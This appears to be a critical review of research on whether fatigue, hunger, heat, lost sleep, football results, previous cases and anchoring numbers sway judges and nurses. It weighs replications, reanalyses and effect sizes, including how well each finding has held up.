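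A much smaller study, *Tired Judges?* (2022) by Torres and Williams, had partly similar results. It examined 284 bail hearings before two New Jersey judges, using case order and session length as measures of fatigue. Both measures are open to the objections raised against the parole study. The results suggested that fatigue affected the bail amounts both judges set but reduced only one judge's engagement with the proceedings. According to Shroff and Vamvourellis, the study found no sign that fatigue affected how often the judges departed from prosecutors' recommendations. With only two judges, it is hard to tell whether the results reflect a general tendency or the judges' personal habits.

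### Judges who became more lenient

In *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects* (2023), Plonsky, Chen and colleagues analyzed 386,109 asylum decisions by US immigration judges and 20,796 jury decisions from an eighteenth-century London criminal court. In both, decisions drifted in the other direction, becoming more lenient later in the sequence. The trend continued across breaks, which should have interrupted it if fatigue were the cause.

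Plonsky and colleagues think that people who decide many cases want to be consistent, or at least to appear so. If they fear that others will expose an inconsistency, they may start to favor whichever side is more likely to challenge a ruling. The drift was stronger among more experienced decision-makers, as this explanation predicts. The asylum data cover more than 300 times as many rulings as the original parole study. Whether or not the explanation is right, the data show that a case's position in a sequence can predict decisions for reasons other than tiredness.

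Research on Ramadan comes closer to testing hunger. During the month, observant Muslims don't eat or drink between dawn and sunset, so the length of the fast depends on the season and latitude. Fasts on the same day can differ by up to two hours between districts of India. *Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) used this variation to compare criminal verdicts. Courts in both countries randomly assign cases to available judges, so non-Muslim judges provide a comparison group.

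Muslim judges' acquittal rates rose by about 4 percentage points in Pakistan and 7 in India with each extra hour of fasting. The extra acquittals did not appear careless. In India, where Mehmood and colleagues could follow cases to the higher courts, each extra hour lowered the chance that an appeal would overturn a Muslim judge's decision by about 1 percentage point, from an average of 22 percent. Acquitted defendants were no more likely to face new charges.

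Muslim judges decided only 3,849 of the cases analyzed in Pakistan and 19,995 in India, so the estimates are less certain than the total of roughly half a million cases suggests. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 8.3 points in Pakistan and from −0.5 to 14 points in India. Acquittals by non-Muslim judges also rose with the length of the fast, by about 1 point an hour in Pakistan and 3 in India, though neither rise was statistically significant. In each country, the hourly rise was about 3 points larger for Muslim judges, but that difference is no larger than its standard error if the two groups are treated as independent samples. The contrast is clearer across whole months, because Muslim judges in India acquitted about 20 points more often during Ramadan than at other times, while other judges' acquittal rate did not change.

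Wu (2026), in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction*, obtained the same figures from the original data and code and calls the finding robust. But the Pakistani result lost statistical significance when Wu allowed for similarities between cases decided in the same month. This check deserves some weight because judges across Pakistan fast for similar hours in a given Ramadan, so the number of independent comparisons is closer to the number of Ramadans in the data than to the number of verdicts.

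Fasting is also a religious practice that involves prayer and emphasizes restraint. One of the researchers, quoted in *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), compared the "idea of clemency" in the ritual to the spirit of Christmas. Judges whom Mehmood interviewed in Pakistan agreed that they were too lenient during the month. The study therefore cannot isolate the effect of hunger. But it makes it hard to claim that hunger generally makes judges harsher, since any such effect would have to be weaker than that of the ritual.

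### Nurses on telephone helplines

Medicine offers better conditions for a test, especially on telephone helplines, where nurses take whichever call comes next. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), from a team led by the psychologist Julia Allan, covers about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses at NHS 24, the Scottish helpline. The cautious choice is to have the caller see another health professional the same day. The odds of this choice rose by 5.5 percent with each call since a nurse's last break. They rose by 49 percent on average from just after one break to just before the next, which would raise a referral rate of 50 percent to about 60 percent. The time since the start of the shift made no significant difference.

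Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, ran a stricter test on 231,076 calls to 174 nurses at the Swedish helpline 1177. Their paper is a registered report, a format in which researchers submit their hypotheses and analysis plan to a journal before they have the data. This prevents them from choosing the analysis that gives the result they want. Reviewers criticize the plan, and the journal then agrees in principle to publish the results whatever they are.

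This matters more than usual for decision fatigue because the theory rarely predicts what a tired person will do. Researchers have counted prescribing an antibiotic as the easy option in some studies, and not ordering a cancer screening as the easy option in others. A researcher who finds almost any trend over the day can therefore describe the choice that becomes more common as the less demanding one.

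Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* records that Allan and Mona Maier, another researcher who studies decision fatigue, reviewed the plan. They objected to a prediction that tired nurses would give more of both the highest and the lowest urgency ratings, and the Swedish team replaced it with a prediction of higher ratings overall. They also thought a gap of up to 60 minutes between calls was too long to count as a break, and the final plan set the limit at 40. The team got the new data only after the journal accepted the plan in May 2024.

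Nurses at 1177 rate the urgency of each call on a five-point scale. Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings, to be safe, and would fall back more often on their own most common rating for that type of complaint. The main tests used a small part of the data, which the team had selected by rules fixed in advance:

- *End of shift against start of shift.* Morning and afternoon shifts overlap after 1 p.m. By then the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for about half an hour and taken 4. Both groups drew calls almost at random from the same callers. This sample had 9,648 calls.
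- *Before against after a break.* The second sample had 4,940 calls from stretches in which a nurse took at least five calls in quick succession on each side of a break.

At the end of a shift, urgency ratings were higher by a Cohen's d of 0.05, with a 95 percent interval from just under zero to 0.10. The odds of choosing the usual rating were 7 percent higher, with an interval from 6 percent lower to 20 percent higher. Before a break, both differences were slightly in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The team designed the study to detect a d of 0.2, half the effect reported from a Swedish orthopedic clinic, and all four intervals exclude an effect that large.

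Andersson and colleagues put more emphasis on their Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without an effect. Each of the four tests favored no effect by more than 22 to 1. These ratios overstate the evidence because they depend on the range of effects assumed to be plausible beforehand. The model used a standard deviation of 10 for a rating scale that runs from 0 to 4, so most of that range is impossible, and this biases the comparison against a small but real effect. With a standard deviation of half a point, the end-of-shift urgency ratings would not strongly favor either conclusion. The study rules out a large effect but not a very small one.

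It also shows how cruder methods can mislead. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 percent of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3 percent at 6 p.m. and 21.1 percent at midnight. This rise need not reflect fatigue, because people call about different problems at different hours and doctors' offices close in the evening, but many earlier studies would have treated it as evidence of fatigue. Calls were also about 15 seconds shorter at the end of a shift and about 15 seconds longer before a break. Either result could have been mistaken for fatigue, since a tired nurse might ask fewer questions or take longer over each one, but the team had declared beforehand that it would not count call length as a test.

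Both the Swedish and Scottish studies found that shift length has little effect, and their results differ only on breaks. Andersson and colleagues had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, so they may have counted some paperwork as rest, which would hide part of a real effect. The Swedish nurses also used a decision-support system that guided them through the caller's symptoms. But the Scottish analysis used several measures of workload, and only those based on the last break showed an effect. The Swedish evidence is stronger on balance, but breaks may still have a modest effect in some services.

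Studies of fatigue in medicine are split. In *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 studies and discussions, 72 of them quantitative. About 45 percent of the statistical tests found significant decision fatigue, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected if there were no effect and every test were sound. But this share doesn't show how large the effect is, and a daily change in the mix of patients would repeatedly produce significant results even without fatigue. Maier and colleagues also report that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly. Despite their own findings, Shroff and Vamvourellis think that so many careful field studies are unlikely to all be wrong. Their argument would be stronger if more of those studies had assigned cases at random.

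### Ego depletion

The idea that decisions drain a limited mental resource got much of its scientific credibility from research on self-control. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term "ego depletion" for this draining in 1998. In a typical experiment, some participants start with a task that demands self-control, such as naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color, while the others do an easier version. Everyone then does a second demanding task. If the idea is right, the first group should do worse on it.

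Published experiments appeared to support this. Hagger and Chatzisarantis's meta-analysis found an average effect size of d = 0.62, as they report in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (2016). Another team then found signs of bias among the smaller studies and, after correcting for it, estimated an effect close to zero.

To settle the matter, Hagger and Chatzisarantis led a preregistered replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. Drummond and Philipp (2017), in a commentary on the replication, explain that participants did an easy or a difficult task with the letter "e," then a test of how quickly they could respond to conflicting cues. The effect was d = 0.04, not significantly different from zero.

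Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the replication's first task was too mild. In Baumeister's version, participants learned to cross out every "e" in hard-to-read text and then had to resist the habit. The replication kept the complicated rules but left out the habit and the hard-to-read text. This is a fair criticism of one procedure, but other large tests have not supported the theory either. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* reports no depletion in data from another multi-laboratory project, and a later preregistered project led by Kathleen Vohs found no significant effect. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, dispute that the Vohs project was a valid test.

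A short laboratory task is a poor model of a day in court, so these failures do not prove that judges never tire. People may also save effort when they are tired without running out of any resource, which is how Andersson and colleagues describe fatigue. But the failures give us less reason to expect that a series of rulings uses up a judge's self-control and that food restores it.

### The size of the effects and the speed of the decisions

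The results are easier to compare as Cohen's d values, converted from percentages and odds in the same way as the parole figures. A positive value means a shift toward the choice the researchers considered easier or safer.

| Setting | Comparison | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli parole boards, newer data | Early and late in a session | 0.7 |
| Arkansas traffic arraignments (Hemrajani and Hobert) | Start and end of a session | 0.37 |
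| Scottish nurses (*Clinical decisions and time since rest break*) | Just after one break and just before the next | 0.22 |
| Arraignments in a large US city (Shroff and Vamvourellis) | 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. | 0.14 |
| Swedish nurses' urgency ratings (Andersson and colleagues) | Start and end of a shift | 0.05 |
| Swedish nurses' urgency ratings (Andersson and colleagues) | After and before a break | −0.04 |

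None of the other settings shows an effect nearly as large as the one in the parole boards. The smallest effects come from the study with the best protection against confounds, which suggests that differences between cases account for part of the larger effects. But the settings also differ in many other ways, and a handful of studies is too few to separate the causes. The table leaves out the asylum and Ramadan studies because they did not find a shift toward severity.

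Hemrajani and Hobert offer two reasons why the arraignments they studied might be more vulnerable than trials. A typical arraignment lasted about a minute, long enough for little more than a first impression, whereas a trial took one or two hours and required the judge to weigh evidence. The stakes were also lower, because a driver who failed to get a charge dismissed could still contest it at trial.

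Speed and low stakes do not explain the whole pattern. Parole hearings were quick but had very high stakes, and they show the largest decline. The Swedish nurses spent a median of 6.6 minutes on a call, about as long as the parole judges spent on a case, and hardly changed. Guidance may matter as much as time, since the nurses had a system to lead them through each call, while an Arkansas judge could drop a minor charge more or less at will. If so, a checklist might protect quick decisions from fatigue without replacing the person who makes them.

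There is little evidence either way about slower decisions. The Arkansas trials are the only direct comparison among these studies, and they concern traffic offenses. The case for handing criminal sentencing to AI because judges get tired therefore rests mostly on studies of hearings and phone calls that lasted a few minutes.

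## Heat, lost sleep, football results and the previous case

The weather, clock changes and football results offer a cleaner test of whether irrelevant events sway judges than meal breaks or the order of cases, which people in a courtroom can partly control. When a court schedules hearings months ahead, it should hear much the same mix of cases on hot days as on cool days, so a difference in the rulings would be hard to attribute to the cases.

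### Temperature and asylum

*Temperature and Decisions* (Heyes and Saberian, 2019) examined about 207,000 asylum cases that US immigration courts completed between January 2000 and September 2004. It compared rulings by the same judge on warmer and cooler days, adjusting for the city and month, the applicant's nationality, the type of case, other weather and air pollution. For each 10°F rise in temperature, judges were 1.075 percentage points less likely to grant asylum, even though they worked in climate-controlled buildings. The average grant rate was only about 16 percent, so this was a relative fall of 6.55 percent.

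The finding passed several checks. It disappeared, as a real effect should, when Heyes and Saberian used the temperature from the day before or after, or from a distant weather station. But Roodman (2025) points out in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* that such checks cannot distinguish a real relationship from a chance one. If refusals happened to be more common on hot days in the sample, shifting the temperatures by a day would remove that pattern whether or not heat had caused it.

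Spamann (2022), in *Comment on “Temperature and Decisions”*, re-ran the analysis from the published data and code and found several errors:

- Seven courts had weather or pollution readings from distant cities. The court in Arlington, Virginia, had data from Arlington, Texas.
- The temperatures covered 6 a.m. to 4 p.m. in Greenwich, not local time. In Los Angeles in winter, that is 10 p.m. to 8 a.m.
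- Carbon monoxide readings were missing for the whole of 2001, so the analysis silently dropped all 47,555 cases from that year.
- In 27 percent of cases, the applicant had withdrawn or abandoned the claim. The analysis counted these as refusals by the judge.

Spamann corrected the errors in stages, then extended the data to 1990–2019. The intervals below are his most cautious, which allow for similarities among rulings from the same city.

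| Analysis | Change in asylum grants per 10°F (percentage points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.07 | −1.88 to −0.31 |
| Correct cities and local time | −0.67 | −1.45 to 0.20 |
| Nearby pollution readings only, with the dropped cases restored | −0.48 | −1.14 to 0.04 |
| Only cases that a judge decided | −0.39 | −1.50 to 0.66 |
| The same for 1990–2019 | 0.27 | −0.24 to 0.79 |
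| Hearing dates instead of completion dates | 0.30 | −0.01 to 0.82 |

The estimate shrank by more than a third when Spamann corrected the temperature readings, and it shrank again when he removed withdrawn claims. Errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller, so correcting them should have increased the estimate. If heat sways judges, the temperature outside the courthouse during working hours should predict their rulings better than the temperature at night or in Texas. Withdrawn claims should also have diluted any effect on judges, according to Roodman.

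The last row of the table deals with a subtler problem. Heyes and Saberian had mistaken the date a court completed a case for the date of the hearing. In about 40 percent of the cases that judges decided, the court completed the case after the hearing date, sometimes because the judge took time to write a decision. Spamann suggested to Roodman that a judge who dislikes refusing asylum to someone's face may put off the ruling, then write it on a day when it is too hot to go out. Refusals would then cluster on hot days even if the heat changed no one's mind. Roodman doubts that this happens often, but he has similar doubts about heat penetrating an air-conditioned courtroom.

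Heyes and Saberian reported fewer grants on hot days, but Spamann's estimate, from about 607,000 cases over three decades, shows slightly more. He thinks the true effect is probably zero, and his confidence interval easily excludes the effect they reported.

### The reply and the review

Heyes and Saberian (2022), in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*, adopted several of the corrections but described their main results as "qualitatively unchanged." Their estimate of −0.97 points per 10°F was barely statistically significant, at just over two standard errors from zero, and it left out applicants from China, who made up a quarter of the cases. When Spamann put those applicants back, the same method gave −0.37, with a standard error of 0.38.

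Heyes and Saberian justified the exclusion by pointing to a special channel that Congress created in 1996 for people fleeing coercive population control. In practice it served mostly women who feared forced abortion or sterilization under China's one-child policy. Heyes and Saberian argued that these cases had different criteria and clearer facts. Roodman takes their point to be that judges had less discretion over Chinese applicants, so heat would have less effect on those decisions.

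The data do not fit this argument. Judges disagreed about Chinese applicants as widely as about others: one never granted them asylum, while another did so 90 percent of the time. When Roodman applied the revised method to Chinese applicants alone, he found that heat made judges much *more* likely to grant asylum. If judges had had no discretion, he should have found no effect. Leaving Chinese applicants out of the 1990–2019 data also leaves the estimate unchanged at 0.29.

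Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, wrote his review as a judicial opinion and found firmly for Spamann. He concluded that the only viable explanation for all the results is "filtration", his term for every way in which researchers, referees and editors come to favor striking results, often without realizing it. Heyes has himself published research on this problem in economics. No one has offered a theory of why heat would affect rulings on non-Chinese applicants between 2000 and 2004 but not rulings in the larger samples.

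Roodman's verdict rests partly on the study's inclusion of nine measures of weather and pollution. In earlier work on other occupations, Heyes and Saberian had presented pollution as the cause and treated temperature as background, but this time they did the reverse. If none of nine unrelated measures has any effect, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5 percent level is 37 percent. Including nine measures is not enough to explain the original estimate, which was almost four standard errors from zero. But the revised estimate is much weaker, and it depends on an exclusion that Heyes and Saberian introduced only after the corrections had weakened their result. Roodman's verdict is an inference from circumstances like these, since nobody can observe filtration directly in a single study.

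### Heat in other courts

Heyes and Saberian also studied California parole hearings from 2012 to 2015 and estimated that the grant rate fell by 1.56 percentage points for each 10°F rise in temperature. Their correction raised the estimate to 3.57 points. Roodman obtained the records for 2016 to 2019 and applied the corrected method. The estimated drop was 0.42 points, about half its standard error.

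Spamann examined about 472,000 criminal sentencing decisions in US federal courts from 1992 to 2003. A rise of 10°F changed the chance of a prison sentence by 0.12 percentage points, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.35, and had no visible effect on sentence length. Heyes and Saberian replied that immigration judges have unusually wide discretion. They may be right, but sentencing judges also have considerable discretion, and this sample is large enough to detect a much smaller effect than they reported.

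Roodman describes three studies that the original paper seems to have inspired. In New South Wales, Australia, Sally Evans and Peter Siminski found that temperature had essentially no effect on criminal cases. Patrick Behrer and Valentin Bolotnyy found that Texas courts dismissed fewer cases on days above 90°F. Convictions rose only slightly, but those convicted received longer sentences and higher fines. In India, Terry-Ann Craigie, Vis Taraz and Mariyana Zapryanova found that convictions became more likely as the temperature rose.

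The Texas and Indian results deserve some weight because they come from different researchers and courts. But Roodman notes that neither has faced scrutiny like Spamann's, and the errors in the asylum study came to light only when someone rebuilt the analysis. Heat may still affect judges in some places, but little evidence remains that it affects US immigration judges.

### The Monday after the clocks change

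When the clocks go forward in spring, people lose about 40 minutes of sleep on average, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Switching to Daylight Saving Time May Lead to Harsher Legal Sentences*. In *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers* (2017), Kyoungmin Cho, Christopher Barnes and Cristiano Guanara used this as a natural experiment, examining US federal sentences from 1992 to 2003. They found that prison terms were about 5 percent longer on the Monday after the change than on the Mondays one week before and after. They found no such difference on other weekdays or in the fall, when people gain an hour. A reader commented under the association's press release that this finding and the parole study together made it obvious that judges should "be replaced by AI."

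Spamann (2018) challenged the finding in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, reporting that the published result came from a different statistical model than the one the article described. The model in the article was better in theory but gave no significant effect. Cho and colleagues had also acknowledged in a note that the difference was not significant without the control variables.

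Spamann's next objection was that the study looked only at the length of prison terms and ignored the judge's choice of whether to imprison. This can make leniency look like harshness. Suppose a judge would normally send ten offenders to prison, two for 6 months and eight for 30. The average term is 25.2 months. If a tired judge gives the first two probation and leaves the other sentences alone, the average prison term rises to 30 months, although nobody has received a harsher sentence. When Spamann accounted for the choice to imprison, the effect became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant. An earlier working paper, *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?* (Spamann, 2017), reported that a second measure of harshness gave the opposite result.

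He also tested the claim on sentences from 2004 to 2016 and found no evidence for it. According to the working paper, sentences in those years were shorter on average on the Mondays after the clocks changed.

The disagreement between the two periods is less surprising given that the original data include hundreds of thousands of sentences but only twelve of these Mondays. If several serious cases happened to end on a few of them, the average sentence would rise for reasons unrelated to sleep. The study is no longer good evidence that judges sentence differently when they are short of sleep, though they may well do so.

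### When the home team loses

Football games are more frequent than clock changes, and betting odds let researchers separate a team's luck from its quality. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, studied judges in Louisiana, where Louisiana State University (LSU) has an enormous following. Before each game, Las Vegas bookmakers publish a point spread, the margin by which they expect one team to win. Eren and Mocan counted a defeat as an upset loss if LSU had been favored by four points or more. If the spread is a good forecast, upsets happen by chance and should be unrelated to the cases a judge hears on Monday.

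The study covered 9,234 first-time offenders, aged 10 to 17, whom 209 judges sentenced during football seasons from 1996 to 2012. In the week after an upset loss, sentences were 32 days longer, or 6 percent of the 514-day average. Close games and unexpected wins had no clear effect, and an upset loss did not make judges more likely to choose custody over probation. The courts assigned cases to judges at random. The process from petition to sentence took 58 days on average, so the defeat could not have caused the offenses.

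The study's weakness is again the small number of events. It includes only 14 upset losses, followed by 781 sentences. The 95 percent interval for the effect runs from about 6 to 58 days.

Eren and Mocan's best evidence that the judges' feelings were responsible comes from where the judges studied. After an upset loss, judges with an undergraduate degree from LSU gave sentences 72 days longer, while other judges gave sentences 11 days longer, as one would expect if the LSU graduates were loyal fans. But the difference between the two estimates is slightly less than two standard errors, if one treats the groups as independent. A law degree from LSU made no difference, although nearly half of the judges had one. Eren and Mocan suggest this is because undergraduates are younger and more impressionable, which is plausible, but they offered that explanation only after seeing the result.

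The extra severity also fell mainly on Black children, whose sentences rose by 43 days, compared with 5 days for white children. At other times, the two groups received similar sentences for similar cases. This racial difference, if real, is more troubling than the average increase, but the evidence for it is weaker because it is significant only at the 10 percent level.

Chen and Loecher (2025), in *Mood and the malleability of moral reasoning*, made a similar comparison for professional football, using 1.5 million US asylum and federal sentencing decisions. Immigration judges granted 1.4 percentage points more petitions on the day after their city's team won than on the day after it lost. The 1.5 million total is misleading because most of those decisions did not follow a game. In their 2019 draft, Chen and Loecher put the number that did at about 22,000 asylum rulings and 58,000 sentences.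 With a full set of controls, the draft's asylum estimate was 1.3 points with a standard error of 0.7, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

Simply comparing rulings after wins and losses is also misleading, because good teams and generous rulings evidently tended to coincide for some reason other than the results. In the draft, the share of petitions granted was about 5 percentage points higher after expected wins than after expected losses. It was also about 3 points higher after upset losses than after expected ones, although an upset should hurt more. Chen and Loecher accept that the betting odds may be correlated with other influences on grant rates.

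Winners had been favorites about 40 percent of the time and losers only 14 percent. On the draft's figures, that difference in odds alone would make grant rates a little over 1 percentage point higher after wins than after losses, which is most of the reported effect.

A fairer test compares results among games with similar odds. In that comparison, an upset loss lowered the grant rate by 2.5 points, with a standard error of 1.1, while close losses and unexpected wins made no difference. The same pattern appeared in Louisiana, in a different court and with different teams. Chen and Loecher used Eren and Mocan's categories so that each study would serve as a replication of the other.

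But the two studies differ on how long the effect lasted. In Louisiana, it lasted from Monday to Friday without clearly fading, then vanished the following week. In the asylum courts, it was gone by Tuesday. Eren and Mocan cite psychological research that found the emotional effects of major sporting events lasted about a week. It is hard to see why immigration judges would recover within two days if juvenile judges needed at least five.

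Chen and Loecher also examined whether football results affected the judges or the lawyers appearing before them. A win raised the chance of success by 3.7 percentage points for asylum seekers without a lawyer, but made almost no difference for those who had one. This suggests that the judges were reacting and that having a lawyer may protect an applicant, but only about 2,200 of the rulings involved people without lawyers. In the federal courts, the share of defendants sentenced to prison fell by 0.6 percentage points after a win, and only among judges born in the state where they worked.

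The paper also reports that bad weather has the opposite effect to a win. Its 2019 draft cited Heyes and Saberian's asylum study as a replication of its weather results, and the two seemed to support each other strongly until Spamann corrected the asylum study. He also analysed asylum rulings from 1990 to 2019 and found no sign that temperature, rain, wind or cloud mattered, even in combination. Chen and Loecher used different measures (rain, high winds and snow), but the weather half of their claim now largely lacks independent support.

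### The influence of the previous case

A judge's last ruling may also affect the next one. In *Decision Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. According to Eren and Mocan's summary, all three groups tended to follow one decision with the opposite one, for reasons unrelated to the merits.

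The gambler's fallacy is the belief that chance produces fewer streaks than it does. If a fair coin lands on heads three times in a row, many people expect tails next, although the odds have not changed. In six tosses, the chance of getting the same result at least three times in a row is 59 percent. A judge who hears six unrelated cases, each with an even chance of deserving to succeed, should make the same ruling at least three times in a row just as often. If such a run seems suspicious to her, she may search harder for a reason to decide the next case differently.

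This pattern is difficult to attribute to confounds. Most of those in the parole study would make neighboring decisions more alike, as would a judge's generous mood, so they would tend to hide the gambler's fallacy. Umpires' calls provide a further check because, unlike asylum rulings, they have a right answer, which depends on whether the pitch crossed the strike zone.

Judges might also alternate between grants and denials more often than chance predicts because they try to keep to a target number of grants, or because they compare each applicant with the last, so that an ordinary claim looks weak after a very strong one. Either influence would still be unrelated to the merits of the case. Daljord and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Israeli parole boards, where one approval made another more likely.

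### Which findings have held up

The evidence is strongest for the influence of the previous case, which appeared in three occupations with very different rules, and the most likely confounds would make it look smaller. The effect of upset losses comes second. Two studies of different courts found the same pattern, but each estimate is only a little more than two standard errors from zero and the timing does not match. Temperature is third, because the result that made it famous did not hold up, though studies from Texas and India keep the question open. The evidence is weakest for lost sleep, since that finding failed both in a better analysis of the original data and in new data.

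The better-supported findings have appeared in more than one set of data. The football researchers also had less freedom in choosing what to test, because they took their definition of an upset from earlier research on football and domestic violence. Careful design does not fully explain the difference in support, because Heyes and Saberian also compared each judge's decisions with that judge's other decisions, had hundreds of thousands of cases and ran many checks.

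The football effects are also small. An upset loss corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.09 in Louisiana and 0.06 in the asylum courts, compared with 0.7 for the decline in the newer parole data. The football estimates may also be too high, since estimates that barely reach statistical significance tend to be larger than the true effect. In asylum cases, the grant rates of judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles of generosity differ by more than 20 percentage points, about eight times the effect of an upset loss.

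An extra month matters to the child sentenced to it, but upset losses are rare and account for less than 0.1 percent of the variation in the length of the Louisiana sentences.

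## Anchoring experiments and the inflation of published effects

Studies of court records always leave some doubt about whether the cases themselves differed. An experiment removes that doubt by giving every participant the same case and randomly varying an irrelevant detail. In most experiments on legal judgment, that detail is a number. People who consider a number before they estimate something tend to give an answer close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Blind or Biased?*, Englich (2006) describes the classic demonstration. After a wheel of fortune had produced a number, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African, and the answers moved toward that number.

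### The dice experiment

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) describes the best-known legal anchoring experiment. Participants read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the German penal code. They rolled dice to determine the prosecutor's demand and wrote the result on their questionnaires. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the demand was always three or nine months on probation. Participants said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence.

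Participants who rolled a nine, which set the demand at nine months, gave an average sentence of about eight months. Those who rolled a three, which set it at three months, gave about five. Yet 79 percent of the participants said that the demand was not relevant to their decision.

Kahneman describes the participants as German judges with an average of more than fifteen years on the bench. According to Englich, they were junior lawyers with some initial experience in criminal courts. Practicing judges and prosecutors, with an average of thirteen years' experience, took part in a companion experiment without dice, where they read that the demand was a random number. They too gave longer sentences after the higher demand. Random numbers did influence experienced professionals, although the popular version is wrong about who rolled the dice.

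Both experiments were small. The one with dice had 52 participants and an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.80, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.4. The one with judges and prosecutors had 39 participants and a d of 0.71, with an interval that starts barely above zero. Three earlier experiments, with 19, 44 and 16 participants, used a rape case. In one, a computer science student played the prosecutor. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered 12 months.

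Even if the reported effect is taken at face value, the dice explain only a small part of the disagreement among the participants. If half of them see each number, a d of 0.80 puts the two group averages 0.4 standard deviations above and below the overall average. This adds 0.4², or 0.16, to a within-group variance of 1, so the dice account for about 14 percent of the total variance. The other 86 percent is variation among people who read the same file and rolled the same number, and whose sentences ranged from one month to twelve.

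### Experiments on sitting judges

American researchers have tested larger groups of judges at training conferences, using written cases. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) reports four studies with more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years. They awarded more compensation when they knew of a legal cap on damages, and their sentences for two offenders depended on which one they sentenced first.

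Their earlier experiments found large differences in damage awards. In one, federal magistrate judges set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Almost all rejected the motion, but they awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had not seen it. In another experiment, administrative law judges assessed a worker's mental anguish after a wrongful dismissal. The median award was $6,250, but it was $50,000 when the worker mentioned that someone on a court TV show had received $415,300.

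These numbers had some relevance. Rachlinski and colleagues concede that the judges could have taken the motion as a sign that the case was worth little, or the television award as a sign that the case was serious. Among the studies of judges they reviewed, they regard only the dice experiment as direct evidence that a transparently irrelevant number has an effect. But they add that rolling dice is so strange that participants may not have taken the task seriously.

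The effect on months and years may come from how people use a scale. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon, whose work Rachlinski and colleagues describe, found that people gave a lower estimate of a giraffe's weight in pounds if they had just estimated a raccoon's. Estimating the raccoon's weight did not change their estimates of the giraffe's height, or of how many grand pianos would balance it. The first number seems to have distorted their use of the pounds scale without changing how big they thought a giraffe was. If judges do the same, two of them may agree on how serious a crime is and still give different numbers of months. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack favor a different mechanism, in which a high demand makes incriminating arguments come to mind more easily, as it did in their fourth experiment.

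### How well legal anchoring holds up

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 93 effects from 29 studies, with 2,177 legal professionals or law students and 6,372 laypeople. The average anchoring effect was d = 0.58 when studies compared people who saw a number with people who saw none, and d = 0.91 when they compared people who saw a high number with people who saw a low one. Professionals were slightly less susceptible than laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant.

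The team then looked for signs that weak results were missing. Small studies are imprecise, so their estimates should scatter widely on both sides of the average. If those on the low side are absent, researchers have probably left weak results unpublished. The trim-and-fill method estimates how many are missing and adds artificial ones to restore the symmetry. It added 14 effects to each group, which reduced the averages to 0.40 and 0.62, a drop of almost a third. Egger's test, which checks whether small studies report systematically larger effects, also indicated bias.

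Bystranowski and colleagues warn that such methods work poorly when the true effect varies from study to study, as it probably does here. The corrected figures are therefore rough, but the effect remains substantial even after correction. The few unpublished results they obtained do not settle whether the published effects are inflated. In the comparisons with a control group, the ten unpublished effects averaged 0.73, while the published ones averaged 0.54.

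Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the dice experiment, and replications of related claims have had mixed results. *Subliminal anchoring* (2005), by two of the dice experiment's authors, reported that numbers shown too briefly for people to notice could still shift their estimates. Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, failed to reproduce this in two large preregistered experiments. In 2024, Röseler and others repeated experiments by the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, including some from *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*. They found anchoring again, but the factors that supposedly strengthened or weakened it made no difference.

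A wider analysis of 2,601 effects, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, found a similar result. The average effect remained large after correction for extensive publication bias, but it was smaller or absent when people saw a number without comparing it with anything. Participants in the dice experiment had to compare, because they were asked whether the demand was too high or too low. A judge who sees a number in a newspaper may be much less affected.

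### What a written case leaves out

A judge in a real trial hears witnesses, reads a long file and usually gets competing proposals from the two sides. The judge may remember similar cases, has to give reasons, and knows that a real person will serve the sentence. The written case used in an experiment leaves out most of this, and a number in a one-page summary is hard to overlook. Participants may also guess that the researchers want them to use it.

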